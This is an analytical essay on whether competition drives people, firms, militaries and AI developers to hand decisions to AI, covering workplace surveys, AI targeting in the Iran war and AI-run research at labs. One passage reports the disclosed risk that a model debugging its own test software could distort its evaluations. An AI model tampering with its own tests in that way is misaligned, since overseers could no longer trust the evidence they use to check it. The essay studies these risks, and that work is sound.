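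Employees who say they rely on AI too much may mean that they let it decide, or only that they are slow without it. The pressure employees report could come from a manager, a colleague or their own ambition. Forty-two percent would rather risk mistakes with AI than look "slow" or "replaceable", which is the answer closest to indirect coercion. But GoTo does not report whether the employees who feel pressured are also the ones who skip the checks. The youngest workers report both more pressure (76 percent) and more over-reliance (62 percent), which is consistent with a link between the two, though they may rely on AI for other reasons.

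A larger American survey by SHRM, the human resources association, found less use. It covered more than 5,000 workers and reported in June 2026 that 41 percent used AI in their work. Among people early in their careers, 45 percent felt pressure to use it. The survey included many industries and job levels, which may explain why its figures are much lower than those for office workers.

### Mandates and leaderboards

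Some of the pressure comes directly from employers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the online-shopping company Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of all staff, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. An engineer may therefore adopt AI to keep her job, without worrying about competition from her colleagues.

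Leaderboards make colleagues compete more directly. An employee at Meta built one that ranked the company's more than 85,000 staff by how many tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) they used. It displayed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend", according to Munis (2026). In May, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce also inflating their use.

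A high place on such a leaderboard is valuable almost entirely because it puts an employee ahead of others. Wasted tokens produce nothing useful, and if everyone wastes twice as many, the ranking stays the same. But while a drug can harm the person who takes it, the employer pays for most of the wasted tokens and can end the contest. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta and Amazon had soon dropped their rankings. The employees who wasted tokens also didn't let AI decide anything important, so a company that measures delegation by counting tokens will overestimate it.

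People may also do more with AI when nobody tells them to. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing and interviewing staff at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Counts, writing for the university, reports that employees using AI worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require their use, according to Harvard Business Review's *AI doesn’t reduce work—it intensifies it* (2026), and many workers found it rewarding to do more. The study covers one company and has no comparison group, so a busy year could explain some of the change.

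Walther, a visiting scholar at Wharton, gives competition a larger role in explaining the same pattern. Managers see that AI speeds up work and raise their targets. Employees then hand over harder tasks to meet the targets, lose practice and come to depend on the system. Firms have to follow one another, so higher expectations cancel the gains, which Walther compares to the Red Queen's race. The essay offers no data on this cycle, but there is some support for the claim that expectations rise. Schawbel cites a Gallup finding that 54 percent of managers say AI has raised expectations at work. The Berkeley study supports the claim that workloads grow but suggests that some people take on the extra work because they like it.

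### Do firms adopt AI because their rivals do?

Firms in the same industry may adopt AI at the same time because they copy one another or because the same new product suits them all. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing what firms believe about their rivals, much as the experiments on study drugs changed what students believed about their classmates.

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders?*, ran an experiment with 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries in late 2025. They asked each firm to guess what share of similar firms had invested in AI. On average, firms' guesses for their own country were 14 percentage points too low. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the true shares at home and in Germany, France and Italy. Those firms planned to put 10.13 percent of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33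 percent among firms that weren't told.

The researchers then used the errors in the firms' guesses to separate the effect of domestic rivals from that of foreign ones. When a firm expected one percentage point more of its domestic rivals to invest in AI, it raised the AI share of its own planned investment by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign firms had no significant effect.

This is good evidence that firms respond to one another, but it doesn't show why. A firm may fear falling behind, or it may take its rivals' investment as a sign that AI is profitable. Only the fear would make it adopt something it would rather avoid. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in markets not dominated by a few firms, which fits both the fear of falling behind and the prediction that adoption is faster where rewards depend on rank.

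An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers gives less support. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave similar information to half of about 3,000 Italian firms. The information raised the share planning to use robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans for AI, although the experiment could have missed a modest one. The effect on robots was also somewhat larger in markets that a few firms dominated. That is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of rivals drove the effect, though the difference could be due to chance.

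Both experiments measured plans rather than spending, and a firm can invest in AI that only gives advice. Pressure from technologically advanced peers also leads firms to overstate their AI investment, according to *Caught up in the AI rat race*, which compares firms' public statements with what they actually invested. A manager who reads such statements may be trying to keep up with rivals who have invested less than they claim.

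### How much of the gain is shared?

AI helps many of the people who adopt it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three randomised experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who got an assistant that suggests code completed 26 percent more tasks, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent.

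But developers may do more tasks without producing much more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The most advanced tools were agents that complete a task by themselves. Developers who used these on top of earlier tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

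The gain shrank again when measured by how much people used the software. Across four large app marketplaces, developers published more new apps in total from mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. If many more apps share the same amount of use, one developer's success comes partly at the expense of others, as with a gain in rank. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the extra apps may be poor or that people may need time to find them. They did not cover software that companies write for themselves, where a faster developer may bring a lasting benefit without taking anyone's customers.

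They attribute the shrinking gain from code to releases to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. Suppose that code *X* and human review *H* matter equally. Output is then

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

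If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. A firm that wants more than that has to find more reviewers, make them faster or let AI do some of the reviewing. So when AI speeds up only the writing of code, firms are more tempted to let it judge the code too.

### A company that doubled its output

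In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one software company set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer merged into the company's code. He and colleagues studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month before he set the goal and 44.3 in April 2026.

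Little changed when the order came. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising over months of use. The main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 to 18 percent, and one of those increases was not statistically significant. The developers chose when to start using AI, so it is hard to say exactly how much AI contributed. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so most firms would probably gain less.

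Nobody had ordered the developers to give up human judgment, but pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

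Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically, which is clearly delegation. Approval without comment is harder to classify. A reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add, and reviewers approved half of all changes without comment even before AI wrote most of the code.

Delegating the reviews seems to have done little immediate harm. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost reviews had not been catching many mistakes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and outages, and code that becomes hard to maintain. If those problems appear years later, the company will have set its policy without accounting for them.

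The pattern is less clear across other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with a trace of AI. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

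### Judgment that people give away freely

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on people letting AI decide in everyday life. It draws on 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

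The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could take judgment away from a user. The AI might distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. The user might let the AI make moral judgments, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Or the user might let the AI choose their actions, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as the AI wrote it. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

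Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be 76,000 severe cases.

These ratings cover only the potential for harm. 0.018 percent of conversations showed signs that the user had actually acted against their own values. Some users, for example, sent a message the AI had drafted and then told the AI "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret following its advice.

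Competition probably doesn't explain most of these cases. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 percent of those about software development. People who ask an AI how to answer a boyfriend are seldom trying to keep up with a rival who uses one. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, although less often when there were signs that they had acted against their values. Many people seem to hand over personal decisions because it feels good at the time.

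Sharma and colleagues counted help with technical tasks as harmless, so their low rate for software would usually not include a developer who accepts every line of code without reading it. The rate therefore does not show that developers keep control of their work, and the study is better evidence about private life than about the workplace.

In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common. But the increase may only reflect a change in who gives ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

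If users prefer an AI that decides for them, companies competing for users have a reason to offer one. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this with a model that predicts which answers people prefer, a kind of model developers use to train AI systems. On 360 prompts written to invite harmful deference, selecting the answers the model scored highest made such deference neither much more nor much less common. On these prompts, at least, training of this kind would have done little to encourage or discourage deference.

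### Wrong advice and lost practice

Experiments on automation bias show how people can hand over a decision without meaning to. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with advice that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the advice was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. No group read the images without advice, so some of the drop may have occurred because the images shown with wrong advice were harder.

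Another experiment did include people working without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a problem designed to be too hard for the AI of 2023. Consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who did not. Today's systems might well solve that problem, but users still have to recognise which problems the current system gets wrong.

Neither experiment involved competition, so automation bias can occur without it. But competition could make the bias worse by leaving people less time to check. At the software company, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and He and colleagues cite warnings from earlier research that people over-rely on machines when they can't keep up with what they supervise.

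People may also lose the ability to check the AI's work. The best-known evidence is a colonoscopy study that Raitner discusses in an essay on AI as a workplace drug. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

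The doctors may have got used to waiting for the tool to point things out. But every centre introduced it, so there was no comparison group to rule out other causes, such as different patients or a heavier workload. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were just paying less attention, a lapse they might have recovered from quickly. In the GoTo survey, 39 percent of employees said AI was eroding their skills and making them less intelligent, but this is weak evidence because few people can judge that about themselves.

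### Usefulness, fashion and cost cutting

The simplest explanation for the spread of AI at work is that it helps. Among employees who use it, 88 percent told GoTo that it had benefited them. But people can misjudge whether it helps. He and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. Similarly, volunteers on stimulants put more effort into knapsack puzzles and got worse results. AI tools have improved since that 2025 trial, and in the controlled single-task experiments that He and colleagues list, developers worked 21 to 56 percent faster with AI.

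Fashion probably explains some of the haste. In the GoTo survey, 43 percent of IT leaders said their company did not measure the return on its AI tools very well, yet 62 percent said AI took more than a fifth of their budget. Sellers encourage this spending. GoTo says American businesses could gain more than $2.9 trillion a year by using AI fully. To get this figure, it multiplied employees' guesses of how many hours of their work AI could do by the average wage and the number of American office workers.

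Even a monopoly would replace people with AI to save on wages. Shopify told managers to show that AI could not do a job before they asked to hire someone for it. Competition can strengthen this motive, because a firm with higher costs may lose customers.

These explanations overlap, and the evidence supports some steps of the competitive account better than others. Many workers feel pressure, and some firms plan to invest more when they learn that rivals have invested. At the software company, an output target led to less human review. No study yet follows the whole chain from a rival's adoption to a decision that someone would rather have kept. Demand for a rule that binds everyone, like the demand hockey players showed in their secret ballots on helmets, would be stronger evidence. But in the GoTo survey, 92 percent of employees wanted their company to keep or increase its spending on AI.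 They may like the tools and still object to letting them make decisions, which the survey did not cover.

### Where people kept the decision

Some firms have returned decisions to people after poor results with AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Klarna could switch back fairly easily because customer-service staff are quicker to hire and train than, say, experienced loan officers.

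Laws can keep a decision with people even when every firm would save money by automating it. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Such a rule works only if the person really decides. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each algorithm-flagged claim they rejected. Cigna disputed this account.

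European data-protection law addresses this problem more directly by restricting decisions that seriously affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, such as an automatic refusal of credit. In December 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign off on decisions that follow the score.

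Fear of blame also discourages some people from using AI. In the GoTo survey, 83 percent of employees worried that they could be blamed or fired for an AI mistake, and 31 percent had hesitated to use AI for that reason. But people can also blame AI for their own mistakes. Of the same employees, 26 percent thought it safer to blame AI than to admit an error, and 17 percent had done so. Air Canada tried something similar in 2024, after its chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

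## Does competition push armed forces and AI developers to let AI decide?

Armed forces and AI developers have more reason than most firms to fear falling behind. An army that decides slowly can lose soldiers, where a lender would lose customers. An AI developer may never catch up if its rivals' systems are already helping to build their successors. But these organisations may also delegate decisions to AI for reasons that have little to do with their rivals' choices, just as airmen took Benzedrine to stay awake, regardless of what German crews were taking.

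### Where AI acts in a military strike

Armed forces call the steps of an attack the *kill chain*. *What is the kill chain*, an explainer by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, divides it into finding an object, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon, attacking and assessing the result. The table uses five simpler steps to show how American forces use the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describe most of these uses.

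| Step | What AI does | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks out vehicles and people in drone and satellite images | Looking at what the software flagged, and for what it missed |
| Identify | Combines images, radar and electronic communications, and summarises documents | Judging whether the object is really a military target |
| Nominate | Lists targets by type and ranks them | Deciding which ones belong on the list |
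| Approve | Suggests a unit, a weapon and a line of attack | Checking the target and ordering the strike |
| Strike | Reads damage reports afterwards and drafts a new list | Carrying out the attack |

No missile is fired unless the officer approves the strike, so Maven makes a default recommendation at the approval step. The software makes approval very easy. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that commanders could go from identifying a target to attacking it "all from one system".

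AI can also shape a decision before anyone approves a strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in Syria in 2019 against the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his account. The commander gave the order, but might never have considered it without the software.

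### Why speed rewards delegation

Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in place for 20 minutes after firing. The attacker needs 20 minutes to detect and identify it and another 10 to approve a strike, so the launcher escapes. If AI cuts detection and identification to 5 minutes, the total falls to 15 minutes and the strike succeeds. The enemy then learns to move the launcher after 12 minutes. The attacker can save little more time on detection, so the obvious step to shorten is the 10-minute human approval.

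The enemy crews in this example only have to drive away quickly, which takes no AI. Naval defence is a similar, real case. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers 20 kilometres in about half a minute, and since 1980 American warships have carried Phalanx guns that can detect, track and fire at such missiles automatically. Navies accepted this delegation because people were too slow to stop the missile, whether or not the enemy had automated anything.

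Some of the military benefit of AI's speed comes from being faster than the enemy. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". An enemy with similar software would react faster too, so neither side would be ahead. Both would have less time to check their targets, and civilians would bear much of the harm from the extra mistakes.

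### How many minutes per target?

The time for review depends on the number of targets and the number of people checking them. If *N* reviewers each work *h* hours a day, and *k* of them have to check each of *V* targets, each reviewer can spend

60*Nh* / (*kV*) minutes on a target.

Suppose reviewers work 12-hour days without breaks, and an intelligence analyst and a lawyer both have to check every target. The numbers of reviewers below are invented.

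| Targets a day | With 10 reviewers | With 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 minutes | 3 hours |
| 342 | 11 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.6 minutes | 18 minutes |

If the number of targets rises tenfold, an armed force needs ten times as many reviewers to check them to the same standard. Software can generate more targets overnight, but training analysts and military lawyers takes years. Commanders can therefore strike fewer targets than the software proposes, accept shorter reviews or let AI do some of the checking.

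Israel's campaign in Gaza may show how brief human review of AI-selected targets can become. In 2024, intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a militant by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the report and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, a person still approved every strike but mostly accepted Lavender's output. Hamas had no comparable system that Israel needed to match.

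### A thousand targets in a day

The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help within 24 hours, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Stanley said in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, that 2,000 targets were struck with AI's help within 96 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 342 a day.

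The Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record" in March, which gives it long-term status in the US military. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September. Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

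Albergotti explains that fixed sites such as bases usually come from lists that the military has compiled over decades, with scrutiny from its lawyers. Reviewers look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The totals above therefore do not mean that someone had only a few minutes to check each target on the first day. Time pressure is probably worse for targets that forces find during the fighting. According to Klare, the system can assess the damage from one attack and produce a new target list within minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing targets is "exceedingly small".

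This speed may have brought less advantage than commanders hoped. By July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of targets on their list, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein thinks leaders mistook the pace and scale of strikes for victory. Similarly, software developers with AI agents wrote far more code but published only slightly more releases. An armed force that rewards officers for the number of targets struck would overestimate the value of delegating decisions to AI.

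### What caused the Minab school strike?

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, next to a Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, while the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175. President Trump said without evidence that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting next to the school.

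The accounts of the cause agree that the military was using outdated information, but they differ on whether AI contributed. Klare summarises a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. According to that summary, the command's maps did not show that the building, once part of the base, had long been a school, and the site ended up on an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision. But officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and blamed "human error in wartime".

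Albergotti's sources, most of them unnamed, also blame people. They say the compound was probably on a list that human analysts had built, and that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. An internet search would have found the school, and a comparison of old and new satellite images would have shown its new walls and separate entrance. Software could have made that comparison, but reviewers normally request it only after they notice something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

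The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, describes failures in the military's intelligence databases and says that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. O'Connor cites other press reports that mention ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

The evidence so far suggests that bad records are a more likely cause of the error than a bad recommendation from AI. Automation bias could still have played a part if reviewers trusted the list because it appeared on an official screen, but they could have trusted a list written by people for the same reason. The pace of the war is also hard to accept as an excuse, because a school doesn't move as a missile launcher can, and analysts had years to correct the map. If haste mattered, it was probably because commanders wanted to hit so many places at once.

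Official findings might settle some of this, but the Pentagon had published none by 26 November. It assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has kept it since. As of June, the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

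People may also cite Minab as a reason to use more AI. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic check against services like Google Maps could catch such mistakes, and this seems right. In the model's terms, such a check could reduce the outside cost. But Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that military AI tools lack features to protect civilians because armed forces seldom request them. Like the lenders in the payoff model, an armed force that doesn't bear the harm has little reason to pay to prevent it.

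There is little evidence that AI targeting has protected civilians so far. Shabibi studied American operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's software in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased. The US had also loosened its rules for strikes there that year, which alone could explain the increase. The number of strikes in which the military used the software remains classified, so researchers can't compare strikes with and without it.

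### American and Chinese rules on human judgment

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than a rule that a person must approve every attack. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, but weapons that defend a ship or base against fast attacks under human supervision can be exempt. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

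The directive also covers weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets to people who then order strikes. The directive sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many targets one person can approve in a day, so an officer who approves 1,000 recommendations without reading them may technically comply with it.

China's public position sounds stricter but has large gaps. At the United Nations in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It later defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that the definition covers only those nobody can stop after launch, which few armed forces would want. In a 2021 position paper, China said weapon systems should remain under human control, while Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up command. Much less is known about how Chinese officers review targets in practice.

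In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, because neither seems to have wanted to automate that decision, and the agreement includes no inspections. Agreement on conventional weapons has been harder to reach. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed a declaration on military AI, but the US and China did not. Reuters reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

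### Is there really an arms race?

Some researchers think talk of a race is part of the problem. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such rhetoric could start a race where none yet existed, and make governments less willing to cooperate on safety. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He still worried that countries might rush untested systems into service out of fear of one another.

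The talk may also exaggerate what rivals can do. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese defence experts saw serious obstacles to their military's AI plans, including poor data and systems they could not fully trust. American officials who read only Chinese statements of ambition would miss these obstacles. The articles are dated and AI has improved greatly since, so they are better evidence of a habit of exaggeration than of China's current abilities.

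The United States has made this mistake before, in the late 1950s, when many American politicians and officers believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The US still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false alarm helped build support for the programme, but fear of a Soviet lead can't have been the only reason for the build-up, since it continued after better intelligence arrived.

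Whether exaggeration drives a race depends on the rivals' incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side adopts a technology regardless of what the other does, so a false report about the other side changes nothing. In an assurance game, such a report can make both sides adopt a technology that neither would have adopted otherwise. Critics of race talk therefore assume that armed forces would hold back if their rivals did. That may be true of fully autonomous weapons, which many officers distrust. It is less plausible for software that helps a commander hit missile launchers, because the commander wants an advantage whether or not the enemy has similar software.

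People can also underestimate their rivals, as the firms in the European experiment did. Those firms planned to invest more in AI after learning the truth. Accurate information about another military could likewise slow a race or speed it up.

### Did officials adopt AI because rivals had it?

In the 2017 memo that created Project Maven, the Pentagon said the military needed AI to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". But the project's first job was to sort drone footage from the campaign against Islamic State, which had no AI for the Pentagon to match. The military was collecting footage faster than analysts could watch it, so the immediate reason for using AI was overworked staff, much as tiredness was the immediate reason for using Benzedrine.

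The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" force, makes the competitive argument more directly. It describes AI's transformation of warfare as a race and says the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfectly aligned AI. Hegseth issued the strategy before the war, so officials did not invent this argument as an excuse after Minab. The strategy is good evidence that fear of losing a race made the Pentagon willing to accept more risk.

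There is weaker evidence that the Pentagon was responding to something a rival had actually adopted. Files show that the Royal Navy became interested in Benzedrine because of reports that German troops were using Pervitin. No public document shows that officials gave AI part of the targeting process through Maven because they had learned that China had done so, though any such document would probably be secret. For now, the record better supports the view that the Pentagon wanted a general edge over potential enemies than that it was imitating one.

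### How much of their research do AI developers delegate?

AI developers are limited by computing power rather than by the speed of battle. To improve a model, researchers choose a goal, think of experiments, write the code, run it on expensive chips and interpret the results. Managers then decide whether to release the new model. A company can hand any of these steps to AI and keep the others.

AI developers have delegated coding more than any other work. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, though people may still specify what they want and check the result. In a survey published in December 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, its engineers and researchers said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. Models have improved a lot in the year since, so the share they can fully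 delegate is probably higher now. The gap between use and full delegation in the survey is still a good reason not to measure delegation by the share of code AI writes.

Choosing experiments takes more judgment, and AI recently did it better than human experts in at least one test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) used eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, which helps separate research judgment from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, and Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power.

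At that rate, a developer whose model chose the experiments would need about 43 chips to learn what a rival using human experts learned from 100. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so if the trend was steady, they overtook the best expert attempts only about three and a half months before Opus 5.5. A developer that had good reason to keep people in charge of experiments at the start of 2026 would have had to reconsider by the autumn.

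The study measures the temptation to delegate rather than how much laboratories have delegated. Eight tasks can't represent a whole research programme, and a company's most experienced scientists might do better than the recruits. People also chose the problems the model worked on, so it didn't have to decide whether a company should work on coding, medicine or safety.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how these jobs can be separated in practice. Engineers decide what counts as an improvement by writing a program that scores possible solutions. The AI then chooses thousands of experiments, proposing new code, keeping what scores well and trying again. In 2025 Google said that the system had found a better way to schedule tasks in its data centres, which recovered 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources. It had also cut the total training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent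 by speeding up part of the process.

That separation is harder to keep when no simple score exists. If a model runs 500 experiments and recommends five directions, managers who choose among the five still make the final decision but may never hear about a sixth. They are much like the official who sees a clearance file after AI has made the "little tiny decisions" in it. To set goals independently, the managers would need people who still understand the research well enough to question the shortlist.

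People also formally approve releases. Under the Anthropic safety policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a model meets the company's requirements. But AI can influence the evidence they see. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software used to test it and to analyse the results. The company noted the risk that a misaligned model could distort its own tests.

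### Do laboratories delegate because rivals do?

A developer without competitors would still want 2.3 times as much from its chips. The shared gain could also be large, if better experiments lead to more useful or safer models for everyone. The time pressure on Anthropic's testers could equally have come from a rival's release date or an internal deadline. Nothing the leading developers have published shows that one of them gave AI control of its experiments because another already had.

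Their safety policies come closer to documenting the effect of rivals, though on a different decision. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception. Both companies stated in advance that their restraint depended partly on their rivals, as in an assurance game. Some AI company employees have since asked for government help in pacing automated research, which suggests that they, like the hockey players, might welcome a rule that bound everyone.

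Competition also affects which developers armed forces work with. Klare reports that the military combined Claude with Maven in late 2024. The government later barred Anthropic from supplying the military because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited others, including OpenAI, to replace it. The penalty came from a customer, but it was effective because rivals were willing to do the work. Anthropic lost the contract, and its refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI elsewhere. This is closer to selection than to indirect coercion, since the mix of suppliers changed while Anthropic kept its limits.

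## Would many separate handovers add up to a loss of human control?

A bank that lets AI approve loans, an army that lets it suggest targets and a laboratory that lets it choose experiments have all given up some judgment, but other people can still restrain them. Customers can leave the bank, voters can replace the government that commands the army, and regulators can inspect the laboratory. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these restraints would weaken if enough organisations replaced people with AI. In their account, people lose influence because firms, governments and individuals keep making choices that benefit themselves. They do not assume that AI systems conspire against anyone or suddenly become far more capable.

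### Why institutions have served people

People steer institutions on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have had more influence, though less visibly, because institutions have needed them to function. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they need most people to obey the law without being forced to. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights, whether or not they cared about their subjects.

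A government also needs people to carry out its orders, which limits what it can do to its citizens. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces held back. East Germany, which had given children steroids, ceased to exist within a year. A government with automated police would depend much less on officers who might refuse an order.

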